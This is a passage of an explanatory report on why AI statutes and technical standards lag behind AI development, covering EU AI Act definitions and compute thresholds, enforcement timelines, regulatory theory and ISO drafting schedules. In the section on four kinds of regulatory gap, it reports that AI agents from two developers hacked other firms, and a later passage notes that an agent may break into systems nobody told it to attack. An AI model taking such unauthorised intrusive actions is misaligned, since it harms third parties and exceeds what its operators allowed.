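# Why AI standards and statutes fall behind the technology they define, and what that costs safety

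## What definitions do in AI rules, and how they are changed

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through written texts, which apply only to the things their definitions describe. Legislatures pass statutes, which bind whoever falls within their scope. Experts agree on technical standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and companies follow these by choice unless a law gives them effect. Both kinds of text take years to write and often years more to revise, while AI developers release new kinds of system within months. A rule can therefore describe the systems of a few years ago and miss the ones people use today, or impose duties that make little sense for newer ones. If that happens with the most capable systems, those that could do the most harm will have the fewest effective rules.

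The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the first comprehensive AI statute anywhere, according to the *AI Act* overview page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text, in which Article 3 contains seventy definitions.

### Models, agents and compute

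A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, typically text and images from across the internet, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The model is only the trained core. The Act calls a chatbot or coding tool built around it an AI system.

The Act's legal term for roughly the same thing is "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model. Article 3 defines it as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release.

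An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by running code or sending messages. Most current agents combine a foundation model with software that lets the model use tools. The term comes from engineering, and Article 3 does not define it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. It appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it fairly easily, although the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

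### From definition to inspection

A definition in an AI rule determines which systems the rule covers, and therefore who has duties under it. Carrying out those duties produces tests and reports that a regulator can inspect. A definition can reduce risk only through these tests, reports and inspections, so if an early step fails, the later ones fail too.

An imaginary company in California trains a chatbot model on internet text using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wants to sell access in Europe through an app and a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software use the model.

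Article 3 defines a GPAI model partly by its "significant generality" but gives no number for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The chatbot model generates language and used 300 times that much compute, so it probably counts. The number is only an indication, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech does not count, even though it meets both criteria, because it does one narrow thing. A model trained with less compute than the threshold still counts if it is unusually general.

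The company becomes a "provider" when it places the model on the EU market under its own name, even though it is based in California. Releasing the model through an API, download, cloud service or app counts as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

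As a provider, the company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, and must give information about its model to the businesses that build on it. It also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of its training content and a representative in the EU. None of these duties requires the company to look for dangerous behaviour in its model.

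That requirement depends on a further definition. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a GPAI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is therefore classed as a model "with systemic risk". The Californian model was trained with three times that much compute. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The company may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite the compute, and the Commission then decides. Had the company stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the presumption would not apply, and the testing duties would apply only if evaluations showed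 comparable capabilities or the Commission itself designated the model.

Inspection is the last step. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require risk mitigation, ask a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so the process works at least as far as requesting information. However good the definition is, how much checking follows depends on staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36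 people.

The Act can also apply to the same model separately, through the products that others build on it. If a recruitment firm uses it to sort CVs, the resulting system is "high-risk" under the Act, and its provider has a long list of duties. Almost none of those duties apply if a garden centre uses the model to answer questions about roses.

A system outside the AI Act is still subject to data protection, consumer protection and product safety law, and criminal law applies to people who misuse it. Developers also test models when no law requires it. When a definition fails to cover a system, the loss is the legal guarantee that someone will test it and show the results to a regulator.

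### Who writes the texts, and who can stop them

Six kinds of text contain or interpret these definitions. They differ in who can change them and how easily.

| Text | Who writes it | Who can block it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (here, an EU regulation) | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Parliament or Council | Yes |
| Vocabulary standard | Expert committees of ISO and its sister body IEC | National standards bodies, by vote | No |
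| Harmonised standard | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies, by vote; the Commission, by not citing it in the EU's Official Journal | No, but compliance with it creates a presumption that the law is met |
| Delegated act | The Commission, within a power that the statute grants | Parliament or Council | Yes |
| Guidance | The Commission | No legislature has a veto; the EU's Court of Justice can reject the reading | No |
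| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others | The Commission, by not accepting it as adequate; a company can decline to sign | No |

Changing a definition in a statute takes another statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), passed in July 2026, rewrote the EU's definition of "safety component", a term that helps to decide whether AI inside a machine or a medical device counts as high-risk. Lawmakers thought the old wording was unclear and risked covering too many systems, so a definition can be too broad as well as too narrow. The new wording depends largely on what the provider intends the component to do. This is clearer, but it also gives the provider's own description of its product a good deal of weight in deciding whether strict rules apply.

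A delegated act is quicker because the legislature has already authorised the Commission to make the change. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the 10²⁵ threshold in this way when technology makes it necessary, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council. The power covers the thresholds and the benchmarks and indicators that go with them, but not the wording of Article 3.

Vocabulary standards are voluntary and the furthest removed from the law, but even their old definitions can help shape how a regulator interprets it. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission checked its reading of what it means for an AI system to "infer" against the definition of inference in ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, and found no contradiction.

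Harmonised standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into engineering steps, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Codes of practice serve a similar purpose but don't carry that presumption. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, draws this contrast for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, for which the Commission relies on a code.

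The Commission received that code from independent experts on 10 July 2025, according to its notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must tell the AI Office how else it intends to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines cover which models count as general-purpose AI and who counts as their provider, while the code covers what those providers should do.

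Guidance is formally the weakest of the six, but it may be the one that a small developer reads first. The 10²³ criterion appears nowhere in the Act. The Commission consulted on a lower figure in April and May 2025, decided that the smaller models it was based on were academic research projects and so unrepresentative, and published the higher figure in July. No legislature voted on the change. The Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on its guidelines, so a developer below the threshold can reasonably expect no enforcement, though the guidelines don't bind the courts.

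### Three kinds of delay

Enactment lag is the time during which no rule exists. For example, there were no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models as of October 2026, and the Commission had not yet requested any.

Revision lag is the time between a change in the technology and the change in the text that defines it. The list of banned practices in the 2024 AI Act did not name systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. So-called nudification apps then spread widely. In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council banned such systems, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material, citing "technological and societal developments" since 2024.

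Application lag is the time between a rule's adoption and the day it binds and a regulator can enforce it. The new ban entered into force on 27 July 2026, the date that the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives for the whole amendment, but companies had until 2 December to comply. The wait was longer for GPAI models and came in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the Act's entry into force to 1 August 2024, the start of the GPAI duties to a year later, and the start of enforcement to a year after that. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not finished.

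These delays need different remedies. A faster legislature would shorten the first two but might not shorten application lag, which lawmakers often build in so that companies and regulators can prepare.

### Four faults that go by the name of "gap"

People who complain of a gap in AI law can mean quite different things. Four questions, asked in order, separate them:

1. Does the definition cover the system?
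2. If it does, does any duty attach?
3. If one does, does the duty fit the risk?
4. If it fits, is it in force?

The first "no" identifies the fault.

Much software falls outside the definition without causing a problem. In the Commission's reading, a chess program that searches for moves by fixed rules is not an AI system, and neither is a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. An exclusion is a coverage gap only if the rule was meant to cover the excluded system. Closing the gap takes a new definition, or guidance that applies the old one more broadly if its wording allows.

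The Commission states that the "vast majority" of AI systems, though they meet the Act's definition, carry no requirements under it, since lawmakers chose to regulate only the riskier uses. Nudification apps also met the definition all along. Redrafting the definition in Article 3 would not have helped, because the Act lacked an express ban on them.

An ill-fitting duty is the hardest fault to prove. The 2024 text required every company that supplied or used AI professionally to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among its staff. Two years later, Parliament and Council concluded that this duty was too strict for some companies and softened it to taking measures that support literacy. This is only modest evidence of a real misfit, because they relied partly on what stakeholders told them, and businesses have an interest in lighter duties. The more worrying misfit for safety is the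 opposite kind, in which a company complies fully with a rule and the danger remains. For instance, testing a chatbot's answers may reveal little about what the same model does when it can run code.

CV-sorting tools illustrate the last fault. In December 2026, they meet the definition and belong to the high-risk class, but the duties for that class do not apply for another year. Even if those duties are well designed, protecting job applicants during that year would require an earlier start date rather than better wording.

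The distinction matters most where the facts are new. In *AI must remain under human direction*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. A lawyer who doubts that reach could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the definitions don't cover the agent, that no duty covers what it did, that the duties concern some other kind of harm, or that the Commission could not yet enforce them at the time.

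## Theoretical explanations of why rules fall behind

Scholars explained why law trails technology decades before AI agents existed. The best-known explanation is the "pacing problem", the idea that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) credits Larry Downes with its clearest statement. Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally, and he thought this was mostly good.

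The law professor Gary Marchant, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), took the opposite view and attributed the problem to two causes. One is that legislators write laws as if the facts will not change. In 1990 the US Congress set a graduated scale of duties for states with too much ozone in their air and tied it to the federal ozone limit then in force, although the law already required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and a long legal dispute followed.

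Marchant's other cause is that the institutions are slowing down. Agencies must produce more and more analysis to issue a rule that will survive in court. Legislatures take up a subject briefly, often after a disaster, and may then leave it alone for decades. In 1958, for example, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

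These cases prove that law can lag behind technology, but not that the lag is growing. Marchant's evidence that technology is accelerating consists of transistor counts, gene databases and patent filings, while his evidence about law consists of cases like these two and many quotations from experts who think the rules in their own field are behind. The two kinds of evidence have no common unit, and twice as many transistors do not require twice as many laws. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law scholar at the University of New South Wales, had already pointed out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most new technology creates no need for law to catch up, since murder is a crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

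### The control dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge offered a different account in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know what those effects are while they can still change the technology. Early on they don't know, and by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or urban smog. Decades later the harms were obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

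On Collingridge's account, even a very fast legislature would face delay, because evidence of a technology's harms emerges only through use. The term "pacing problem" makes this delay sound like the result of slow lawmaking.

Collingridge gave up on better prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. The advice applies to rules as well as machines. By Collingridge's test, a compute threshold that the European Commission can amend by delegated act is preferable to a definition that only a new statute can change.

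Croy found a flaw in Collingridge's case for easy correction. Monitoring and spare options cost money, and nobody can say how much to spend on them without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could foresee far more about it than about a car in 1908. That seems right for AI too. Developers cannot list everything a new model will do, but they can guess that a model that writes good code will be somewhat useful to hackers.

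*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that Collingridge's dilemma is real but much less disabling than his wording suggests. Regulators did well when a technology was new but its hazards were familiar. Millions of dirty cars reached the roads before governments cleaned them up, but the pollutants were known substances that engineers could measure. Regulators also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but happen in a limited number of facilities or standardised machines run by competent organisations. They did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and diffuse capabilities that nobody can define precisely.

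The effects of foundation models look hard to predict, since their capabilities are broad and their misuse depends on people. Some features make them easier to control and others make them harder. Few companies can train the largest models, which resembles nuclear power, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy it. The article counts late control as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime, a condition that matters a great deal for AI safety.

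### How a text goes wrong

Neither account says much about what happens to the words of a rule. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorted the legal problems that follow new technology into four kinds:

- People may need a special law where none exists, as with railways. The EU's ban on nudification apps was a response of this kind.
- It may become uncertain how existing law applies. Before in vitro fertilisation "mother" had one meaning, but afterwards one woman could supply the egg and another give birth.
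- A rule may cover too much or too little for its purpose. The US disability discrimination law protects people with a current impairment, and probably not someone whom an employer rejects over a gene that may cause illness later.
- A rule may become obsolete. A 1992 US law compensated copyright owners for digital copying onto tape, and then people started copying over the internet.

Application lag is missing from the list.

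Much of this happens to rules even without technological change, so Bennett Moses asked what new technology adds. Part of her answer rests on two kinds of vagueness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed that "vehicle" clearly covers a car but less clearly covers roller skates, a doubt that a careful drafter can remove by listing what counts. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of language, noticed that even a careful definition leaves doubt about things nobody has yet imagined. A lawmaker can therefore be faulted for failing to mention roller skates, but not for failing to mention an unforeseeable machine.

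The legal theorist Roger Brownsword calls the result regulatory disconnection and distinguishes two forms. Disconnection is descriptive when the words of a rule no longer match the technology, and normative when the technology unsettles the values on which the rule rests. The United Kingdom's 1990 law on embryo research defined an embryo in terms of completed fertilisation. Scientists then learned to make embryos by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the law covered cloned embryos anyway, because they fell within what Parliament had set out to regulate. A court can sometimes repair a descriptive disconnection this way, without any new text, but it has much less standing to settle a normative one, such as whether society wants cloning.

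### Precise rules, open standards and neutral drafting

The usual advice to drafters who fear all this is to be "technology-neutral", which means regulating results and leaving the technique open. Bennett Moses tested the advice on an imaginary rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. The rule is unfair to any other brake that works as well, so a drafter might instead require every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road. That treats all existing brakes alike, but it would rule out a newly invented car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, even though that car serves the rule's purpose of saving lives. The drafter can instead ban harmful collisions, but an inventor can defeat that too. Only a law requiring everyone to preserve human life is safe from every invention, and it would give a car maker no guidance on what to build.

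General rules therefore give less guidance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow worked out when that loss is worth accepting. Lawyers call a general duty such as "take reasonable care" a standard, but this report calls it an "open standard" to avoid confusion with ISO's technical standards. Kaplow distinguishes precise rules from open standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a precise rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what an open standard requires afterwards. Precise rules cost more to write, and open standards cost more each time somebody has to apply them.

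To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a precise rule costs €10 million to write and an open standard €2 million. Each time a company or regulator works out what the law requires, it spends €10,000 under the rule and €50,000 under the standard. The rule saves €40,000 per decision, so it recovers its extra €8 million after 200 decisions. If technology forces a rewrite every two years, the rule must reach 200 decisions within two years to break even. Fast change therefore favours open standards, except where the law applies very often. By this reasoning, a precise rule suits a tool that thousands of employers use to sort CVs, and an open standard suits the training of frontier models, which few companies do.

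The weakness of an open standard such as "reasonable care" is that a court may decide what it required only after an accident, leaving the developer to guess beforehand. That is tolerable when an insurer can pay for the damage. But when harm is irreversible, most of a rule's value lies in what it makes people do before the harm occurs. The EU's AI Act combines open standards with precise rules. "Significant generality" is an open standard, which the Commission's guidance supplements with a number. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a precise rule, softened because providers can contest it.

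### Why nobody rewrites the old text

A regulator may know that a definition is out of date and still be stuck with it for years. Part of the delay is deliberate. According to Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, regulators prefer to wait until a technology has spread and settled, because the evidence they need doesn't exist earlier and many inventions never catch on. AI developers also have more evidence than outsiders, since they can study a model for months before anyone else sees it.

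New wording then needs other people's agreement. If the vote fails, the old wording stays in force, so a proposal succeeds only if everyone who can block it prefers it to the existing text. Each extra party with a veto shrinks the range of changes that can pass. At ISO, a draft needs two-thirds of the participating national members in favour and fails if more than a quarter of all votes go against it. Companies are more likely to follow a text that their own experts accepted, but requiring consensus also lets a minority keep an old definition it is content with.

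Definitions are especially hard to reopen. As Bennett Moses noted, rule-makers sometimes choose vague words because they disagree and want to finish, and anyone who asks for clearer words restarts the argument. Meanwhile, companies have trained staff and written contracts around the old text. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call statutes "sticky" because a law creates its own constituency, and even a bad law stays in place through inertia. Like a technology in Collingridge's late stage, the law has by then become too hard to change.

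Fixed review dates should help by making someone re-examine the rule, but they are set by procedure, not by how fast the subject is moving. A committee with a review scheduled for 2028 can use it as an excuse not to act in 2026. More frequent reviews have drawbacks too. Marchant describes California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars, which regulators reviewed every two years. The reviews let them adjust to what car makers could build, but also led to repeated delays and encouraged strategic behaviour, since a company that expects a rule to soften has less reason to prepare for it.

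### How old is the text in force?

In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology. Part of the resulting lag can be calculated. If a text reflects the technology as it stood D years before publication, and a new edition replaces it every T years, the snapshot is D years old on publication day and ages steadily to D + T years just before replacement. Its average age while the text is in force is therefore D + T/2.

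Suppose a standard takes three years to write, comes up for review after five, and then takes three more years to revise. The drafting time D is 3 years and the time between versions T is 8 years, so the text in force is 7 years old on average and 11 at its oldest, counting from the start of drafting.

ISO's rules make these inputs reasonable, if a little pessimistic. They require a committee to review each international standard within five years of publication, and the three standard project tracks last 18, 24 and 36 months. A committee may start revising before the review is due, but it may also confirm the text unchanged at the review, which lengthens the delay.

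| Case | D (years) | T (years) | Average age | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review after five years, then a three-year revision | 3 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Same, but the committee confirms the text once before revising it | 3 | 13 | 9.5 | 16 |
| Three-year revision that starts on publication day | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Eighteen-month drafting, with revision starting on publication day | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

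In this model, shortening drafting lowers the average age more than shortening the wait before revision. T is that wait, R, plus the time the revision takes. If a revision takes as long as the first edition did, then T = R + D and the average age is 1.5D + R/2. Cutting a year from drafting therefore lowers the average age by 18 months, while cutting a year from the wait lowers it by six. Drafting time has the larger effect because it makes each edition older at publication and also keeps the previous edition in force longer.

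Setting D at 3 assumes that the experts fixed their picture of the technology on the first day of a three-year project. Committees do update drafts, and if they took in new developments until a year before publication, the figures for the main case fall to 5 and 9. For a statute, the model must also include application lag. EU lawmakers agreed the AI Act's terms in December 2023, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than two and a half years later.

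An old rule is not necessarily wrong. A definition of "training data" might work as well after eleven years as when it was written, while a list of the most capable models would be useless within months. How closely actual AI standards match the theoretical model depends on their publication dates, and how age affects a compute threshold depends on how fast developers scale up.

### The case for leaving the law alone

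Many scholars think the worry about lag is misplaced. Their economic argument comes from finance, where a company that can invest now or later has a valuable option to wait and learn. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this to legislatures. Passing an AI law now gives up that option, so the law's benefits must also make up for losing it.

Suppose a rule has an even chance of suiting a technology, and yields a benefit of 10 a year if it does and a loss of 8 a year if it doesn't. Over ten years, a rule that nobody can repeal has an expected value of 50 − 40 = 10. If the legislature instead waits two years, learns whether the rule suits, and passes it only if it does, the expected value is half of eight years at 10, or 40. But if the legislature can repeal an unsuitable rule after two years, acting at once is worth 50 − 8 = 42, slightly more than waiting. The value of waiting comes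 mostly from the difficulty of changing the law, so making revision easier weakens the case for delay.

Even when law is hard to change, two things can remove the advantage of waiting. First, a disaster may happen during the wait. In the first version of the calculation, waiting was ahead by 30, and a 3% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, which the rule would have prevented, cancels that lead. Second, waiting helps only if the uncertainty shrinks. Margan accepts the general case for letting technologies mature but doubts that it works for AI, which may have changed again by the time regulators understand it. Rinehart responds to worries about human extinction by saying that detection matters more than prevention. But detection requires someone with a duty to look and report, which is a reason to have some law now, and it helps only if there is time to act after detecting a danger.

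Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes a stronger, legal version of the argument. It holds that the general law of contract, negligence and fraud could already handle new technologies before they arrived, and that special statutes mostly entrench large incumbents and early mistakes. In the case of AI, he and Frazier point out that defamation has never depended on whether a human wrote the words, so courts can apply it to a chatbot's falsehoods. When a self-driving car crashes, courts can ask the usual questions about defects and negligence. They add that one large market's regulatory mistakes can spread to others. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and brought with it flame retardants whose possible toxicity people understood only later.

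Historical cases support both sides. Business records once counted as evidence in American courts only in their original form, which made no sense for computer printouts, and many judges changed the rule. The food additive law of 1958 is a strong example of the kind of entrenched mistake Dickinson describes. In railway safety, by contrast, the general law was the problem. From 1842 American courts held that railway workers had accepted the risks of the job, so employers often owed an injured worker nothing. When better brakes and couplers became available, companies had little legal reason to buy them. In 1890, according to figures that Bennett Moses cites, only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. Congress required safety equipment in 1893.

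The railway case is the better guide to dangerous AI because liability applies only after an injury, helps only those who can show who caused it, and covers only what the defendant can pay. These limits have little to do with how old the law is, and they mean that liability does not oblige a developer to test a model before release. General law also has gaps when software acts without instructions. Computer crime statutes typically require a person who intended the intrusion, but an agent may break into a system that nobody told it to attack. Courts can also be slow. In 2001, a US appeals court complained that it was judging Microsoft for conduct six years old.

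Dickinson and Frazier concede that truly novel, systemic risks may need statutes, but want those to be narrow and temporary. They propose sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. In the model, a sunset after T years caps the text's age at D + T. It also reverses the effect of vetoes, because a minority that could previously keep an old rule in force can now end a good one by refusing to renew it. The opposite remedy is to let officials update the law themselves. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) favours broad delegated powers for the Commission, accepting some loss of democratic legitimacy, and adds that governments could slow the technology down.

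Choosing between these positions requires data that theory can't supply. All the accounts predict that rules on AI will lag, and the model roughly estimates by how much, but theory alone can't establish that the lag has hurt anyone. That requires finding the systems that a rule missed, determining whether a newer text would have covered them, and then checking whether anything went wrong that the newer text would have prevented.

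## Publication dates: how long AI standards take to write and revise

Dates are the easiest evidence of lag to collect. Every standard has a publication date and most have a public project record, so anyone can compare them with the release dates of AI systems. These dates show how long a committee took, but not whether its text still works.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and IEC write AI standards together through a subcommittee, SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States, which send experts to draft the texts and then vote on the result. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, divide the work into stages.

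| Stage | What happens | Time the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee chooses |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts drafts the text | No separate limit |
| Committee | The subcommittee's members comment (often optional) | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | A final yes-or-no vote, unnecessary if the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |
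| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | None |
| Review | National bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | 20 weeks, starting within five years of publication |

If a committee skips no stages, voting and formal comment take at least 36 weeks. That is nearly half of an 18-month project but less than a quarter of a 36-month one. The committee spends the rest of the time drafting and answering comments, which can number in the hundreds for a single draft.

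A committee can change part of a standard by publishing an amendment, which goes through the same enquiry vote. The Directives normally allow two amendments before the committee must issue a new edition, although committees in the joint ISO/IEC programme have sometimes published more. A vote to revise at the periodic review only starts another project, and the old text stays in force until that project ends.

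### Thirty years of AI vocabularies

The first international definitions of AI terms came in ISO/IEC 2382, a general computing vocabulary published in dozens of parts. Part 28 (1995) covered basic AI concepts and expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand. Part 31 (1997) covered machine learning, and two parts published in 1999 covered speech recognition and neural networks. In 2015 ISO and IEC merged the whole vocabulary into one document and kept most of the AI definitions from the 1990s. By then deep neural networks had been the leading method for image recognition for three years.

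SC 42 published a new vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. By then, the definitions of neural-network terms had been in place for 23 years, almost three times the eight-year interval assumed in the text-age model's worked example.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, four months after the new vocabulary came out. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the German record of the project, work on an amendment for generative AI began on 24 May 2024. Drafting took 15 months, and national bodies then voted from 25 August to 17 November 2025, the 12 weeks that the rules allow. The close of that vote is the latest stage listed in the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. The draft's catalogue entry lists it as unpublished and gives its publication date as 17 March 2027, which can only be a planned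 date.

If the plan holds, the amendment will be published four years and three months after ChatGPT's release. About a third of that time passed before the project opened, and nearly another third will pass after the vote, while the committee resolves comments and prepares the final text. The vote itself took less than three months, so a shorter one would have changed little.

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) adds 17 entries to the vocabulary. Several of the terms had been in common use for years, as the dates of the papers that introduced them show.

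| Term in the draft | Paper that introduced it | Wait until the vote closed |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | December 2013 | 11 years 11 months |
| Generative adversarial network | June 2014 | 11 years 5 months |
| Diffusion model | March 2015 | 10 years 8 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 8 years 5 months |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | May 2020 | 5 years 6 months |
| Foundation model | August 2021 | 4 years 3 months |

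These waits overstate how slowly the committee can work. Researchers knew the first four terms before SC 42 was far into the 2022 edition, so the committee could have defined them but left them out. That was reasonable at the time, since most new architectures disappear and a vocabulary that defined them all would be mostly clutter. Leaving out the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots, is harder to excuse because it had already reshaped language processing by 2019.

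The draft gives two definitions of "transformer". One covers any neural network that uses self-attention, a mechanism that weighs the parts of an input against each other. The other requires an encoder and a decoder, as in the original 2017 design, and so excludes most current language models, which have only a decoder. The entry for "large language model" ought to last longer because it refers to "a large number of parameters" without giving a figure, but without a figure it can't be used to settle borderline cases.

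The draft's most relevant addition for safety is a short passage on alignment, which it describes as the effort to keep an AI system's use and outcomes in line with human values and expectations, partly by building safeguards into the system.

SC 42 has already started a second amendment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* gives the start date as 26 October 2025, three weeks before the vote on the first amendment closed, but doesn't state the second amendment's subject. The whole standard is due for periodic review by July 2027, a few months after the first amendment is supposed to appear.

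National and regional bodies then have to adopt these texts, which can add further delay. The European version of ISO/IEC 22989 dates from 2023, a year after the original. ISO and the European body CEN are voting on the amendment in parallel, which should remove most of that wait. China adopted Part 28 of the old vocabulary in 2001, six years after ISO and IEC published it. It published its own AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867, in October 2022.

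### Vocabularies for cars and medical devices

Outside ISO, some committees revise more often. SAE International, an association of engineers, published its vocabulary for driving automation, J3016, in January 2014. It sorts systems into six levels, from no automation (level 0) to a car that can drive itself anywhere (level 5). SAE revised the text in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021, on average every 29 months. All three revisions kept the six levels but changed the terms around them. The 2021 edition, for instance, defined remote driving and remote assistance, because companies had begun to run cars that had nobody at the wheel but could get help from staff at a distance.

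Revising a standard does not automatically update the laws that cite it. California's 2018 regulations for driverless cars cited the September 2016 edition of SAE's J3016 standard. SAE published a new edition two months after those regulations took effect, but the regulations still cited the old one. A legislature can avoid this by citing whatever edition is current, but a private committee can then change the law without a legislative vote.

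National regulators of medical devices agree on common terms through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). In December 2013 it defined "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. In May 2022 it published separate terms for devices that use machine learning, eight months after releasing a draft for comment. The forum can move fast partly because it is a small group of regulators and doesn't need votes from national standards bodies. The 2013 definition has not needed replacing because it depends on the software's purpose and leaves open how the software works.

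### The dates beside the AI systems

The IMDRF's machine-learning terms, ISO/IEC 22989 and China's AI terminology standard all appeared between May and October 2022. ChatGPT came out that November and changed the public's idea of AI.

Two measures roughly show how far AI models have advanced since then. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the other measure, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

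| Date | Standards and law | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | AI parts of ISO/IEC 2382 | |
| May 2015 | ISO/IEC 2382 merged into one document | |
| July 2022 | ISO/IEC 22989 | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4: ECI 126 |
| May 2023 | Commission requests harmonised standards | |
| May 2024 | Generative AI amendment begins | GPT-4o: ECI 129 |
| September 2024 | | First reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini: ECI 136 and 137 |
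| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a preview of the coding agent Claude Code: ECI 142, time horizon about one hour |
| April 2025 | First deadline for harmonised standards passes | o3: ECI 147 |
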